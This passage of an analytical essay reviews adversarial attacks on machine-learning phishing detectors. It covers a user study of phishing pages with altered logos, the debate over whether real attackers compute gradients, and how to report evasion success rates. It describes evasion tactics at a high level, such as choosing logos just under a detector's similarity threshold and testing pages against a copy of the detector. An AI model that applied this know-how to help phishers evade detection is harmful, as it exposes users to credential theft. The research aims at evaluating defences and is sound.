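Hao and colleagues tested this with 150 participants recruited online. One group of 100 saw phishing pages with altered logos, and the other 50 saw phishing pages with the original logos. Each participant looked at 18 screenshots, one for each brand, of which nine showed genuine pages and nine showed phishing pages. Participants rated each page on a six-point scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate", with no neutral option, and explained what had influenced them.

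The altered pages had all passed PhishIntention. The team chose logos with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.87, close to the detector's threshold, because another survey had shown that people find such logos more convincing than less similar ones.

| Group | Phishing pages identified | Genuine pages accepted | All answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered logos (100 people) | 59% | 79% | 69% |
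| Original logos (50 people) | 45% | 75% | 60% |

The difference between 59 and 45 per cent is statistically significant in the team's chi-squared test (χ² = 23.3, p < 0.001). Treating the 900 and 450 judgements of phishing pages as independent gives almost the same χ² value, so the team probably did not account for each person making nine of them. Accounting for this could weaken the evidence, since some people are more suspicious than others.

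Pages with an altered logo thus deceived people less often, 41 per cent of the time compared with 55 per cent for unaltered pages. The alteration helps the attacker only if it increases the share of pages that pass the detector by a factor of more than 55/41, or about 1.34. If 20.8 per cent of unaltered pages pass, as in the rectangle test, more than 28 per cent of altered pages would have to pass. An attacker who tests his page on a copy of the detector beforehand can easily exceed that.

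It is less clear that participants noticed the alteration itself. Among those who correctly identified an altered page as phishing, 23 per cent mentioned the logo, while 36 per cent mentioned other clues, such as the colours, the layout or spelling mistakes, which were also present on the unaltered pages. The two groups consisted of different people, so differences in attentiveness may explain part of the difference in detection.

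Hao and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how well users do, because the participants knew that the study was about phishing. People who open a link while thinking about something else are probably easier to deceive. But the screenshots did not show the page's address, which makes users look worse, since a strange address is one of the main clues a careful user has. Because these two simplifications bias the result in opposite directions, the 59 per cent is not a bound, by the same rule that applies to missing stages. Repeating the study with addresses visible would show how much leaving them out matters.

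The result also cannot be applied to the perturbations by Roh and colleagues, because participants saw carefully chosen logos, not pages with a patterned layer over the whole screen or with half the logo covered. The share of users those attacks would deceive is still unknown.

### Should testers assume an attacker who computes gradients?

Most of the attacks on DynaPhish assume a criminal with the models' weights and the skill to run an optimisation. Many security researchers doubt that such criminals are common. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study from the same year by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose title begins "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They brought together industry and university researchers and could not identify a real attacker who used gradients to craft such an attack.

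*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on network intrusion detection, also argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. Intruders cannot normally see a deployed model's gradients, and the properties of network traffic depend on one another in ways that limit what intruders can change. The argument applies less well to phishing, because PhishIntention's code is public and a phisher controls every pixel of his own page.

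The effort an attack requires may be a better reason for doubt. Yuan and colleagues argue that phishers weigh effort against reward and that most phishing attempts fail even if the page goes undetected, so few phishers will work hard to evade one detector. They tested 12 attacks on 18 phishing detectors that analyse a page's address and HTML code. The realistic attacks that took little effort lowered detection by 3 to 10 per cent, and some detectors withstood the most realistic ones. When the researchers combined changes to the page with changes to the features that the detector extracts from it, one detection rate fell from 0.95 to zero. Changing those features directly would require access to the detector's internal processing, which a phisher is unlikely to have.

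There is reason to test against a strong attacker even if such attackers are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives several reasons for a test, including protecting a particular system from its likely attackers and finding out how the system behaves in the worst case. A study of a spam filter whose attackers cannot access the model will look very different from a study of the worst case for a self-driving car's vision. The paper concedes that real adversaries may have little financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

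A worst-case test is most informative if the system passes it. If the strongest attacker within the stated limits fails, weaker attackers within those limits will fail too, so the tester does not have to guess what criminals will do. DynaPhish failed its test, and the attack's 96.5 per cent success rate shows a serious weakness but does not measure how many phishers will exploit it.

Criminals may also reach the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. It assumes, but does not test, that this is much the same strategy as a gradient attack. Random search usually needs more attempts. One skilled person can also include a finished perturbation in a phishing kit for other phishers to reuse. Ji and colleagues found real phishing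 logos with small, suspicious alterations, which suggests that some phishers already try to mislead logo matchers, by whatever method.

Testers can avoid much of this dispute by reporting results for more than one type of attacker. Roh and colleagues included the white rectangles, which are closer to what an ordinary phisher might try. Hao and colleagues gave separate results for attackers with and without knowledge of the matcher.

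### How to report a result

A useful report of an end-to-end success rate lists the stages that ran and the assumptions that replaced any that didn't. It specifies which pages are in the denominator and includes the result for the same pages without an attack. It also states whether each simplification is likely to make the rate too high or too low.

It should also include the sampling error. For 4,826 successes on 5,000 pages, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 96.0 to 97.0 per cent. This interval covers only the chance error from sampling the team's collection. Many phishing pages are near copies of one another, and the collection is several years old, so the uncertainty about pages online today is larger.

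For the attack that removes all objects, such a report could read: "We drew 5,000 stored screenshots of phishing pages at random, including pages missed without an attack. Under a perturbation made with full knowledge of the object detector, 96.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 96.0 to 97.0) passed as benign, compared with 23.8 per cent of the unaltered screenshots. We ran the object detector, logo matcher and credential-page classifier. We left out the search for a login page, which can only make the 96.5 per cent figure too high, and replaced the test login with an assumption that should change the figure by less than one percentage point. A better attack could succeed more often, and an attacker with less knowledge would probably succeed less often."
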